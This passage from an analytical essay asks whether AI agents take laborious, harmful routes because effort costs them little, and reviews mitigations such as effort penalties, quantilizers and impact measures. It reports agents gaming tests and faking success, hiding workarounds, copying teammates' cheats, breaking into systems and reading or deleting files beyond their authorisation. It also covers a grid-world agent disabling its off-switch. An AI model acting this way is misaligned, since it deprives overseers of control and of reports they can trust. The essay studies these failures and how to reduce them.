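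Krakovna and colleagues would probably not draw the line there, because they count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. In their terms, a developer whose exercises never include anyone to harm has written a faulty specification, and arguably so did the experimenters who always put the coin on the right. But if the specification includes everything a developer could have done better, very little counts as goal misgeneralisation. It seems more useful to ask separately whether the developers correctly scored the behaviour they saw and whether they saw enough of it.

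### Sorting four invented cases

Two questions can help to sort cases. Would a complete specification have ruled out the route? Did training reward the right thing? A complete specification here means everything the person who set the task would have asked for or forbidden if they had thought of every possible route. In each of the four cases below, an agent does something that a person would find too laborious.

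A hotel owner asks an agent to improve the hotel's rating on a review site. The agent writes a separate complaint about each of 3,000 bad reviews, and the site removes several hundred honest reviews as a result. During training, the agent was rewarded whenever a rating went up, whatever the reason. The owner wanted happier guests and would have forbidden the complaints.

A company asks an agent for a report on its old projects. The agent tries 50,000 folders and uses some personnel files that somebody forgot to lock. In training, its developers scored every report correctly, but the agent could open only the files it was entitled to use, so it learned to use any file that opens.

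A resident wants to know why the town council approved a car park. Her AI agent sends the council 600 requests for documents, all of them lawful, polite and relevant, and the two records officers spend months doing little else. The agent's training rewarded honest and lawful help, and taught it to care about other people's time as much as the resident does. When she hears about the officers, she is a little sorry, but says she would have sent all 600 requests herself if she had had the time.

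A shop owner asks an agent to check last year's expenses. An accountant would have checked a sample, but the agent reads all 12,000 receipts, which costs $15 in total. It finds that the shop paid a large bill twice, and the owner is delighted. The agent's training had rewarded it for every error it found, with no penalty for cost.

| Case | Would a complete specification have ruled the route out? | Did training reward the right thing? | Label |
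|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Yes | No | Specification gaming |
| Unlocked files | Yes | Yes | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Records requests | No | Yes | Neither |
| Receipts | No | No | None needed, since nothing went wrong |

The receipts show that an unexpected route can be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which surprised human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. They place solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and say there is no objective way to separate the two. The shop owner was partly lucky, though, because an agent with the same training might spend $1,500 next year to find a three-dollar error.

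The records requests are the case most like the copying example. The agent has the same goal as the resident and gives the officers' interests the same weight she does. She would have done the same if it had been easy, just as the employee would have run a $20 copying program. If specification gaming means violating the user's intentions, this isn't specification gaming, and the agent hasn't learned a wrong goal either.

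From the council's point of view, however, this is specification gaming, because the agent has met the letter of the public records rules in a way their drafters didn't intend. The drafters probably assumed that writing a request would take a person some time, and so saw no need for a limit. The label therefore depends on whose specification we mean. Krakovna and colleagues mostly discuss systems with a single designer, where this difficulty hardly arises.

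Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones because outsiders rarely know exactly what training rewarded. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave informative answers even when they were harmful, as an example of goal misgeneralisation. That is correct only if the people who rated its answers during training would have marked the harmful ones down; if they would have rewarded them, the specification was at fault. The Hugging Face incident is also hard to classify, because OpenAI's training had rewarded some break-ins, but the agents also acted on a false belief about the scorer.

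### Is a separate category necessary?

The existing terms are arguably enough. A manager who assumes that nobody will bother to read four thousand emails is making a mistaken assumption about the environment, which Krakovna and colleagues already count as a cause of specification gaming. A wrongly learned attitude to effort can be a case of goal misgeneralisation under the behavioural definition of Shah and colleagues. In the remaining cases, such as the records requests, the resident and the council want different things, a kind of conflict that existed before AI. If every assumption that fails for AI agents needed its own category, we would also need categories for the assumptions that agents have to sleep and that they cannot copy themselves.

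Reviewing McKenna and Hartzog's article in *Different Kinds of Differences in Kind*, Rebecca Crootof (2026) observes that people who want new rules tend to call a technological change a difference in kind, while those who would rather leave things alone call it a difference in degree. People who worry about effort cost may be tempted in the same way to present it as a new type of misalignment.

Still, classing laborious routes as specification gaming, without discussing effort separately, could lead people to overlook them. The best-known examples of specification gaming are shortcuts, like flipping the Lego block. Someone who learned the term from those examples will look for easy ways to cheat, and might never test whether an agent would copy 40,000 pages or write 3,000 complaints.

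The existing terms also describe where a fault lies, either in the specification or in what the system learned from it, whereas effort helps to explain why a fault that had been there for years begins to matter. Court records, for example, were open to the public long before anyone could search them all at once. On balance, effort seems better understood as a cause of misalignment than as a third type.

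The records requests are still hard to classify, because it would be odd to call them a failure of the agent. If the council wants fewer requests, it will have to charge for them or limit their number, which it never needed to do when each request took somebody an evening.

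## How can a difference in effort be told from a difference in values?

The resident with the 600 records requests said that she would have sent them all herself if she had had time, so we know that her agent had no goal that she didn't share. Outsiders rarely get such a clear answer. When they see an agent take a very laborious route, many would conclude that it must badly want the result, because a person who goes to so much trouble usually does.

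### What effort tells us about people

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, argue that from early childhood, people assume others choose whatever brings them the greatest reward after subtracting the cost. Anyone who knows what an action cost can then infer how much the person who took it wanted the result.

In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each snack once, yet the children understood that it preferred crackers. In another experiment, crackers sat on a high box and cookies on a low one, and two puppets both took the cookies. The children knew that one puppet much preferred crackers and that the other liked both equally. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred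 crackers, although neither puppet had tried to climb.

Even two-year-olds take effort into account when they judge character. In one experiment, they watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another take several tries. When both puppets refused to help a parent with the toy, the toddlers judged the clumsier one to be nicer, apparently because helping would have been harder for it.

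This kind of reasoning works fairly well among people because we have a good idea of what most actions cost them. It can go badly wrong with an AI agent. Suppose an observer sees the agent in the copying example copy the 40,000 pages instead of asking the supplier. The observer knows the harm, the agent's harm weight of 0.5 and the chance that the supplier will agree, but assumes that copying costs the agent $6,667, as it would an employee. If V is the value of the table to the agent, copying can score higher than asking only if

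V − 6,667 − 0.5 × 50 > 0.9 × V − 10

This simplifies to 0.1 × V > 6,682, so the observer concludes that the agent values the table at more than $66,820. The true value is $500. The error is so large because copying only raises the chance of success from 90% to 100%, and the observer thinks the agent is doing thousands of dollars' worth of work to remove a 10% risk. If the supplier had already refused, the observer would infer a value above $6,692, still more than 13 times too high.

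An observer who knew that the table was worth $500 and assumed human effort costs could reach a more alarming conclusion, that the agent wants to damage the site. Under those assumptions, copying makes sense only if the harm weight is below about −132, which means the agent counts each dollar of damage as a gain of more than about $132.

### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

Watching the agent for longer wouldn't necessarily help. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) treats a decision-maker as a combination of values and a planning rule that turns those values into actions, and shows that many such combinations produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a chess player that wants to win and always picks the best move for that goal makes the same moves as one that wants to lose and always picks the worst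 move for that goal. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible ones, so an observer has to assume something about how the decision-maker plans.

The copying agent's planning rule includes how much weight it gives to effort. It might value the table at $500 and find copying easy, or it might know that copying is laborious but give the effort little weight. It might even like loading web pages. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that an action can be rewarding in itself, but they think people normally assume that actions are burdensome and outcomes rewarding, and consider other explanations only when that assumption fails.

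People who study AI agents have some advantages over a child watching a puppet. They know how much computation an action takes, and they can run the same agent on the same task a thousand times, changing one thing at a time. They can often read the agent's reasoning too, but this helps less than one might expect. *Why do models task game*, a collection of experiments on why models fake success, found that models often misrepresented their work without planning to do so in their reasoning. Their reasoning typically contained only something like "Let me summarize what I've done."

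### Other explanations for long routes

Ryan Greenblatt attributes much of the bad behaviour of AI agents to a different tendency, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". He means that the agent tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of everything else. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large research tasks that were hard to check. The models often stopped early, skipped difficult parts and claimed to have finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

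An agent that finds laborious work easy should do the unchecked parts of a task as readily as the rest. An agent that wants to look successful should skip those parts and hide any workaround that its user would object to. Greenblatt's experience fits the second description. The OpenAI model described earlier fits it less well, because although it disguised its attempt to get private solutions so that an automatic check would miss it, it then told the user why. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce these particular problems within a year.

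Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers a broader family of motives, in which an agent wants whatever its training rewarded, such as a high score on the current task. If an agent has such a motive, its behaviour should change as soon as its beliefs about the scoring change, even if the work and the harm stay the same. Redwood Research suggests that describing the new scoring in the agent's instructions could be enough, if developers had described scoring honestly before.

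*Why do models task game* found that cheating by the model DeepSeek v4 Pro depended on whether it thought anyone would check its work, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether it could earn points for partial success. But several models kept improving a piece of software after they had learned that the job was closed and needed no further work. Most people would have been glad to stop. An agent that gives little weight to its own effort might well carry on, although a trained habit of finishing tasks would look the same.

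Both of these explanations start from training. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* says it is generally agreed that some models train on tasks where cheating earns a reward or is the only way to earn one. A model could learn from such tasks to cheat whether or not cheating saves it work.

#### Wanting to be certain

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an agent might steal the answers to a test it could pass honestly because the test's writers might have written down a wrong answer. Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with this remark in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026). He adds that people who worried about AI risk had long predicted that models would go to absurd lengths for a slightly better chance of success.

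This explanation works better combined with low effort than as an alternative to it. Suppose a pass is worth $1,000 to an agent and it is 99% sure its own answer matches the official one. Stealing the official answer is then worth at most $10. Few people would spend an afternoon to gain $10, but an agent that could steal the answer for $5 might do it. Even then, such a small gain can explain a break-in only if the agent gives harm very little weight or doesn't consider it.

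If the agents had doubted only the official answers, they should have stopped attacking once they saw that a flag they had made matched a real one. They kept attacking because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Mowshowitz gave a similar explanation when he wrote that the model was afraid of being marked wrong for hacking only the intended system.

That fear was a false belief, which is another explanation. OpenAI could test it by running the same agents again and telling them truthfully that the scorer looks only at the flag. If the agents then submitted their flags and stopped, the false belief was a necessary part of the cause. It might not be the only part, because a person with the same belief would have had to do days of work to act on it.

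#### Copying other agents

The agents at Hugging Face also encouraged each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

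Effort could explain part of this, since an agent that sees a cheat doesn't have to find one for itself. But some experiments changed only the label on the cheat, so copying it took the same work. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted. Most copied one labelled as rejected, but only 34% cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents that had once seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with no examples to copy (70%, against 32% of agents that had seen none).

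The table lists a way to test each explanation while keeping the effort and the harm the same.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants to look successful | Announce that a reviewer will check how it got its result | It avoids the route or hides it better |
| The agent wants what training rewarded | Describe a different scoring rule | Its behaviour follows the new rule |
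| The agent wants to be certain of the answer | Confirm that its answer is the official one | It stops looking for the official answer |
| The agent has a false belief about the grader | Tell it how the grader works | It submits its answer |
| The agent copies others | Remove the other agents' messages | It takes the route less often |

A low effort cost gives no reason to expect these changes in behaviour, unless the new information alters the agent's chance of success. The explanations can also overlap. For example, an agent that wants a high score may hold a false belief about how to get one.

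### What if the route took no effort?

A thought experiment can sometimes rule out effort as the full explanation without any new data. It asks whether a conscientious person, who gives full weight to harm to others and keeps to the rules they have been given, would press a button that carried out the agent's whole route at once. If they wouldn't, the agent can't have taken the route only because the work was easy.

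Anyone would check all 12,000 of the shop's receipts if it took only the press of a button, so the agent in that case may differ from an accountant only in effort. A conscientious person wouldn't break into Hugging Face for a test score, even if that were just as easy. The agents may have kept going through an enormous amount of work because it took them little effort or because they ignored the effort, but something must also have been wrong with their values or beliefs.

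The NanoGPT contest is less clear. A researcher might well have pressed a button that sent the result to GitHub if they had forgotten OpenAI's instruction to post only to Slack, but surely not if they remembered it and knew that the button also broke through the company's security.

In the copying example, the result depends on when the person gets the button. With no effort cost and a harm weight of 1, copying scores

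500 − 0 − 1 × 50 = 450

Asking scores 440, so even a conscientious person would press the button if they could choose only one route. Asking first and copying after a refusal would score 440 + 0.1 × 450 = 485, so they would write to the supplier if they could do both. After a refusal, the damage to the site still wouldn't be enough to stop them from copying, but a conscientious person would probably treat the refusal as a rule. The agent in the example doesn't, and its low effort cost can't explain why.

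The answer also depends on whom we imagine pressing the button. The resident would have pressed it and sent the council 600 requests, while a more considerate neighbour might have thought of the two records officers and sent ten. Imagining the user tests whether the agent's values differ from the user's. Imagining a conscientious person holds the agent to a higher standard, which the user may also fail.

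A route that passes the test may still have another cause. An agent that wanted only to impress its user might also read all 12,000 receipts. The test also relies on guesses about what people would do if a task took no effort, and those guesses may be poor. Before AI made it easy to apply for hundreds of jobs, many of the applicants Mowshowitz describes would probably have said they respected an employer's time. Kool and colleagues found that even people who noticed no difference between the two decks of cards usually chose the easier one, so we may not know how much of our good behaviour depends on effort. It would be better to give people a real button and see who presses it than to guess.

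### Does avoiding work lead to cheating?

If agents cheat to save work, they should cheat more when the honest work grows. *Why do models task game* includes a task that can test this. A model has to set up an automatic check for type errors, which are places where a program confuses one kind of data with another, and then add a small file to the program and save the change. The program already contains type errors, so the check blocks the change. The model can repair the errors, give up, or cheat by switching off or bypassing the check.

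In an August 2026 follow-up, the experimenters set the number of errors to 10, 51 or 258. They ran Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a small model that doesn't reason before it acts, 100 times at each level and told it to fix any errors it found.

| Errors | Runs that gave up | Runs that cheated | Runs that finished honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 25 | 15 |
| 51 | 64 | 33 | 0 |
| 258 | 76 | 22 | 0 |

(A few runs at each level neither gave up nor saved a change.)

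When the task required more work, the model gave up more often, with no clear change in how often it cheated. The experiment could have missed a change in cheating of less than about 19 percentage points. The model also gave up sooner. With 10 errors, the runs in which it gave up lasted a median of 56 steps, and it attempted some repairs in nearly all of them. With 258 errors, the median was 17 steps, and 71 of the 76 runs ended before the model had changed any existing code.

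The experimenters then kept the 258 errors and added a line about grading. When told that grading was all or nothing, the model began serious repairs in one run out of 100. When told that credit would be in proportion to the errors fixed, it began them in 41. It cheated in 12 runs in each case. The promise of partial credit therefore had a large effect on how hard the model worked and no visible effect on how often it cheated.

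This suggests that a reluctance to work and a willingness to cheat can be separate tendencies in a model. But the experiment covered only one small model, and the cheats were shortcuts, so we don't know whether the model would take a forbidden route that was longer than the permitted one. We also can't be certain that the model was responding to effort. It never estimated how long the repairs would take, and may have just reacted to a large number.

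*Why do models task game* describes a run in which DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing its appearance. The model knew that the automatic test that normally enforced this wasn't running. It considered exploiting the gap but twice decided against it. After more than a hundred steps, it wrote, "Actually, I've spent too much time on this," and submitted a version that was fast enough but looked different.

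A tired programmer might do the same, but the instructions had told the model to undo its changes and leave the work as a draft if it failed, which would have taken hardly any effort. Saving effort may explain why the model stopped trying, but it can't explain why it chose to fake a success instead of admitting failure. The model knowingly exploited the gap like this in only 2 of 77 runs.

### What cheating rates can and can't show

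The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured cheating on a larger scale. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the model takes it to reach its goal in a way the task wasn't meant to allow. In AISI's tests, models have to find a hidden flag by hacking into a simulated system. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI found the cheating with an AI monitor that can miss cases.

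The rates don't measure how much work the cheating took. AISI's definition covers both shortcuts, such as looking up a solution online, and workarounds that may take much more work than the task itself. In one test that was impossible because of a mistake in its setup, a model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into AISI's systems. A person would probably have reported that the test was broken.

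It would help to know whether the models realised they were breaking a rule. Mowshowitz reports, from AISI's results, that GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the rule at least half the time and broke it anyway. In those cases the model either gave the rule too little weight or persuaded itself that the rule didn't apply, and a low effort cost explains neither. The other cases are harder to interpret, since AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

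Changing the instructions can greatly affect how often models cheat, even when the work stays the same. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The warning presumably increased the weight the models gave to the rules, or reduced the expected benefit of cheating.

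The models that still cheated switched from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test, which is often more work. A person who had lost the easy way to cheat might have given up on cheating. This is the part of Kouremetis's results that a low effort cost explains best, though he didn't measure how much work each method took. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly notes that cheats have come to involve more steps and more complicated ones. That could mean that extra steps don't deter models, or just that models have become better at carrying them out.

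#### Could effort explain the gap between models?

The largest differences between models appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) from the security company Gray Swan, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The estimates are imprecise. The one for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 4.1%, with a plausible range from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be an accident of sampling.

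Differences in effort cost probably did not produce this gap. The agent in the copying example copies the pages whenever that costs it less than $35, so a model that could do the job for $2 and one that needed $20 would both copy them. Effort alone could explain the gap only if cheating were worthwhile for one of the two models but not the other in about 62% of the runs.

The difference in effort would also often have to go in an unexpected direction, since shortcuts appeal most to a model that is averse to effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to be far more averse to honest work than GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer could cause that by penalising long answers heavily in training, but Qwen's aversion to effort led it to give up rather than cheat more.

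Differences in ability are a more plausible explanation. A model that can't complete a task honestly has more to gain from cheating. Yet AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot. Comparing versions from the same developer also points to training, though newer versions are usually more capable. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, over three times as often as Opus 5.5, and it is hard to see why the same tasks would be so much more laborious for the older model.

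One of the incidents would clearly fail the button test. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Deleting a file takes a person a few seconds, so a conscientious employee would leave the file alone because a colleague needed it, not because deleting it was too much work.

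### An experiment that varies effort and harm

To measure the effect of effort, experimenters would need to vary effort and harm independently. In the copying example, suppose that copying the supplier's website costs $20 when the site is easy to copy and $100 when it limits how fast pages load. Copying does $50 of damage if the site is sturdy and $150 if it is fragile. The table is always worth $500, and asking always costs $10 and works 90% of the time.

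| Cost of copying | Harm | Agent that counts effort in full, harm weight 0.5 | Agent that counts effort in full, harm weight 0 | Agent that counts 5% of effort, harm weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50 | Copies | Copies | Copies |
| $20 | $150 | Asks | Copies | Asks |
| $100 | $50 | Asks | Asks | Copies |
| $100 | $150 | Asks | Asks | Asks |

When copying the pages takes little effort and does little damage, all three agents copy them, so that case can't be used to tell the agents apart. When the damage rises to $150, only the agent that ignores harm still copies them. When the effort cost rises to $100 instead, only the agent that ignores most of its effort still copies them.

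Human participants should be given the same choices as the agents, with some having to copy by hand and others able to use a program that copies for $20. If those with the program choose as the agents do, a difference in effort is probably enough to explain why people usually behave differently from the agents. If participants with the program write to the supplier when the agents copy, the agents must also differ from people in values or beliefs.

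The agents would need a reason to save money, since they usually gain nothing from unused budget. The experimenters could let them spend what is left on something else the user wants. In some runs, the experimenters should raise the cost by charging more for each page instead of adding steps, because OpenAI found that agents tend to forget instructions during long runs. They would also have to check that the agent had read about the fragile site, or they could conclude that it didn't care about the site when it didn't know the site was fragile.

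*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is a possible starting point. It plants cheats in a widely used set of computing tasks, and software automatically detects when an agent uses one. Experimenters could plant cheats that take 10, 100 or 1,000 steps and vary who gets hurt. They would have to make the cheats inconspicuous, because Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its instructions mentioned a test. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that investigations of a model's motives often find a flaw in the setup instead, and that good test tasks take a long time to build.

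The experiment would also need many runs. With 100 runs at each level, the study of type errors could detect only changes of about 19 percentage points. Detecting a change half that size would take about 400 runs for each of the four combinations of cost and harm, or 1,600 in total. Agents could do this easily, but the experimenters would struggle to find 1,600 people willing to copy 40,000 pages by hand, so the human part would have to use a much smaller website.

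## Would it help to make an AI count effort as people do?

If copying the supplier's website cost $100 rather than $20, an agent that counts effort in full would write to the supplier instead. Developers could try to get the same result in everyday use by adding an extra penalty for the work agents do. They could also limit how hard an agent searches for the best route, penalize it for side effects, or train it to ask before doing something nobody would expect.

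### Charging for effort

A developer can penalize effort by subtracting points for every token in training, or by instructing an agent to count each dollar it spends as three. Both raise the effort cost in the formula for choosing a route. The table applies such penalties to the copying example, with a harm weight of 0.5, and to a harmless job that is worth $500 and costs $200.

| Effort costs multiplied by | Asking | Copying | Harmless job | What the agent does after a refusal |
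|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 455 | 300 | Copies |
| 3 | 420 | 415 | −100 | Copies |
| 24 | 210 | −5 | −4,300 | Gives up |

If effort is counted at three times its real cost, the agent prefers asking the supplier, which scores 420, to copying the site, which scores 415. But it also turns down the harmless job, which would have left its user $300 better off. If the supplier refuses, the agent still copies the site, because 415 is more than the zero it would get for giving up. To make it give up, the developer would have to count effort at almost 24 times its real cost, and the agent would then turn down every harmless $500 job that costs more than about $21.

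Making an agent count effort exactly as people do would mean charging it the $6,667 that copying costs an employee. It would then give up wherever an employee would, but people use agents largely for work that isn't worth an employee's time. Such an agent would never have read the shop's 12,000 receipts, because at a minute each they would take an accountant 200 hours.

A budget can work better than a charge if the user knows roughly what the intended route costs. With a $15 budget, the agent can spend $10 writing to the supplier but can't spend $20 copying the site, even if the supplier refuses. A budget doesn't help when the workaround is cheaper than the intended route. If the intended route costs $200, the agent needs a budget of at least $200, which also covers a $20 workaround.

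Penalizing effort works best when drastic plans take more work than modest ones. A comment on *Laziness in AI* gives the example of an AI that values smiles on human faces. It could speak kindly to everybody or wire up their facial muscles, and if it were penalized for using energy, it would probably choose the kind words.

Often, though, effort is a poor guide to harm. Deleting a colleague's file takes almost no work, while checking receipts takes a lot. Charging an agent for effort can also make shortcuts more attractive. If honest work costs an agent $50 and faking the result costs $1, tripling the charge raises what the agent saves by faking it from $49 to $147. Agents may not respond this way, since the small Qwen model gave up instead of cheating more when its work grew. But developers don't want agents to give up on honest work either.

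Some evidence suggests that making agents do less isn't enough to stop them from overstepping. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models 286 tasks in which an agent could easily do more than its user had authorised, such as posting on a forum when asked only to look something up there. They ran every task at low and high effort settings in three agent programs, 6,864 runs in all. The agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

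This is weak evidence about long workarounds, because each run had a five-minute limit. An effort setting also changes only how much a model works, and doesn't make the model weigh that work against anything. And some agents do cause more problems when they work harder. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort often kept exploring instead of finishing. When a user asked for a sales target from the agent's workspace, the agent searched elsewhere on the computer and read a private finance file.

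### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring route will find any route whose harm the score leaves out. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a less thorough agent called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a list of actions and their probabilities, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected benefit, keeps those that make up the top few per cent of the total probability, and picks one of them at random.

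Suppose 1,000 employees each needed the supplier's table, and the agent's score doesn't count harm at all. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top 10% of what the employees did:

| Route | Employees who take it | Agent's score | Chance that a maximiser takes it | Chance that a 0.1-quantilizer takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the site with a program | 1 | 480 | 100% | 1% |
| Phone the supplier | 149 | 460 | 0% | 99% |
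| Write to the supplier | 700 | 440 | 0% | 0% |
| Leave the table out | 150 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The top 100 employees are the one who copies the site and 99 of those who phone. The quantilizer therefore does 50 cents of damage on average, compared with $50 for an agent that always takes the best-scoring route and 5 cents for a typical employee. Taylor proved that the expected damage from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the original list, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

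A quantilizer tends to avoid routes that people find too laborious, even though it doesn't count effort itself. Hardly any employees copy the site, so the agent hardly ever does, however easy it finds the work. Even after a refusal, if one employee in a thousand would copy the site, the agent would do so at most 1% of the time. But it also loses the benefits of finding work easy. If no accountant ever reads all 12,000 receipts, a quantilizer that learned from accountants won't either.

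*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three simple environments where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop but earned points for leaning forward, and a standard learning agent leaned so far that it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than standard agents in all three environments. Simply imitating the human players worked slightly better than quantilizing in two of them, including the pinball game, the only one where Taylor's guarantee applied.

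Agents make hundreds of choices in a row, which weakens the guarantee. If a quantilizer can make each choice up to 10 times as often as a person would, it can make a particular series of ten choices up to 10 billion times as often. A comment on *Laziness in AI* makes a similar point with the example of an agent building a bomb in ten steps. Even if the agent takes the next step only once in a thousand actions, it will finish the bomb after about 10,000 actions on average, and the agents that got into Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions.

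Quantilizing whole plans would avoid this problem, but the developer would then need a reliable list of how people carry out long tasks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is safe if you pick at random. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. A language model trained only to predict human writing might supply such a list, but people rarely write down every step of their work. Reinforcement learning then moves the model away from what people would do.

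Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it makes an agent worse at everything it does. It describes training agents to plan less far ahead as more promising. In such training, later results don't affect the reward for a step. Instead, a human or AI overseer can reward steps that look sensible at the time. Training would then give an agent no reward for a suspicious step that only helps it a hundred steps later.

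### Charging for side effects

If effort is a poor guide to harm, developers could try to charge for harm directly. They can't list every kind of damage in advance, so researchers have looked for general measures of how much an agent changes its surroundings, called impact measures. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed one known as attainable utility preservation. Besides its main goal, the agent has some auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. It uses them to check how much an action would change what it could achieve:

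penalty(action) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Qᵢ(action) is how much of auxiliary goal i the agent could achieve from then on if it took the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how much it could achieve if it did nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

adjusted reward = reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

where the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(nothing) values and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

In the copying example, suppose the completed table earns a reward of 1 and the auxiliary goals are to load pages from the supplier's site and to send emails. If the agent does nothing, it could achieve 10 of each. Copying slows the site down so much that it could achieve only 2 of the first. At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner's experiments, copying scores

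1 − 0.67 × 8 ÷ 20 = 0.73

Writing to the supplier changes neither ability and works 90% of the time, so it scores 0.9 and the agent chooses it. Reading 12,000 receipts wouldn't change either ability, so it would carry no penalty, which is the main advantage over penalizing effort.

The auxiliary goals in this example happen to include the supplier's site, but Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals also worked in small grid worlds. In one grid, five random auxiliary goals were enough for an agent to reach its goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Breaking something usually gets in the way of many goals at once, so the agent doesn't need to know which goals people care about.

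The method has several known failures. In another grid, the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled the off-switch, and the simplest version disabled it. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so disabling it counts as only a small change in the comparison. If the only auxiliary goal were to stay on, the penalty would be 1 when it should be 250. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing what would happen over more steps, but the agent then needs a good model of the world.

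Other versions create odd incentives. If the penalty depends on how the world differs from one in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal may save it, collect the reward and then throw it away to cancel the penalty. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step prevents this.

If λ is too high, the agent never finishes anything. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty then equalled the scale, which left a reward of 1 − λ, so no agent with a λ above 1 finished. In the copying example, λ would have to be above 2.5 to make the agent give up after a refusal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will still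 do harm. They also note that it requires calculating the best the agent could do on every auxiliary goal, which is hard outside a small grid.

A more basic problem is that the penalty measures changes in what the agent can do, and a laborious route can leave other people worse off without changing that. An agent that rebuilds confidential figures from four thousand emails breaks nothing and can still do everything it could before. Its abilities may also be unaffected when the two records officers spend months on the resident's 600 requests. Even a perfect measure of damage would miss cases where an agent exceeds its authority without doing damage. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 36.6% of the oversteps were in tasks where overstepping did no direct harm to safety or privacy.

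### Asking before an unexpected route

Many of these problems would disappear if the agent described its plan to the user and waited for an answer, but it would have to recognise which plans to ask about. Developers could use agents' habit of estimating how long work would take a person. Writing to the supplier takes an employee about 20 minutes and copying the site takes 222 hours, about 667 times as long. If a route would take a person more than, say, ten times as long as the obvious one, the user probably never considered it, and the agent should ask. To plan its work, the agent would need a separate estimate of how long the work would take the agent itself.

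Asking costs much less than turning work down. An agent that triples the cost it assigns to effort turns down the harmless job, and its user loses $300. An agent that asks first takes perhaps a minute of the user's time, worth 50 cents at $30 an hour, and then does the job. The shop owner would gladly have let the agent read every receipt.

Some harmful routes are quick for a person, so a time estimate isn't enough to identify them. The agent should also ask before continuing when it meets a refusal or a lock, or when a route affects somebody who hasn't agreed to it.

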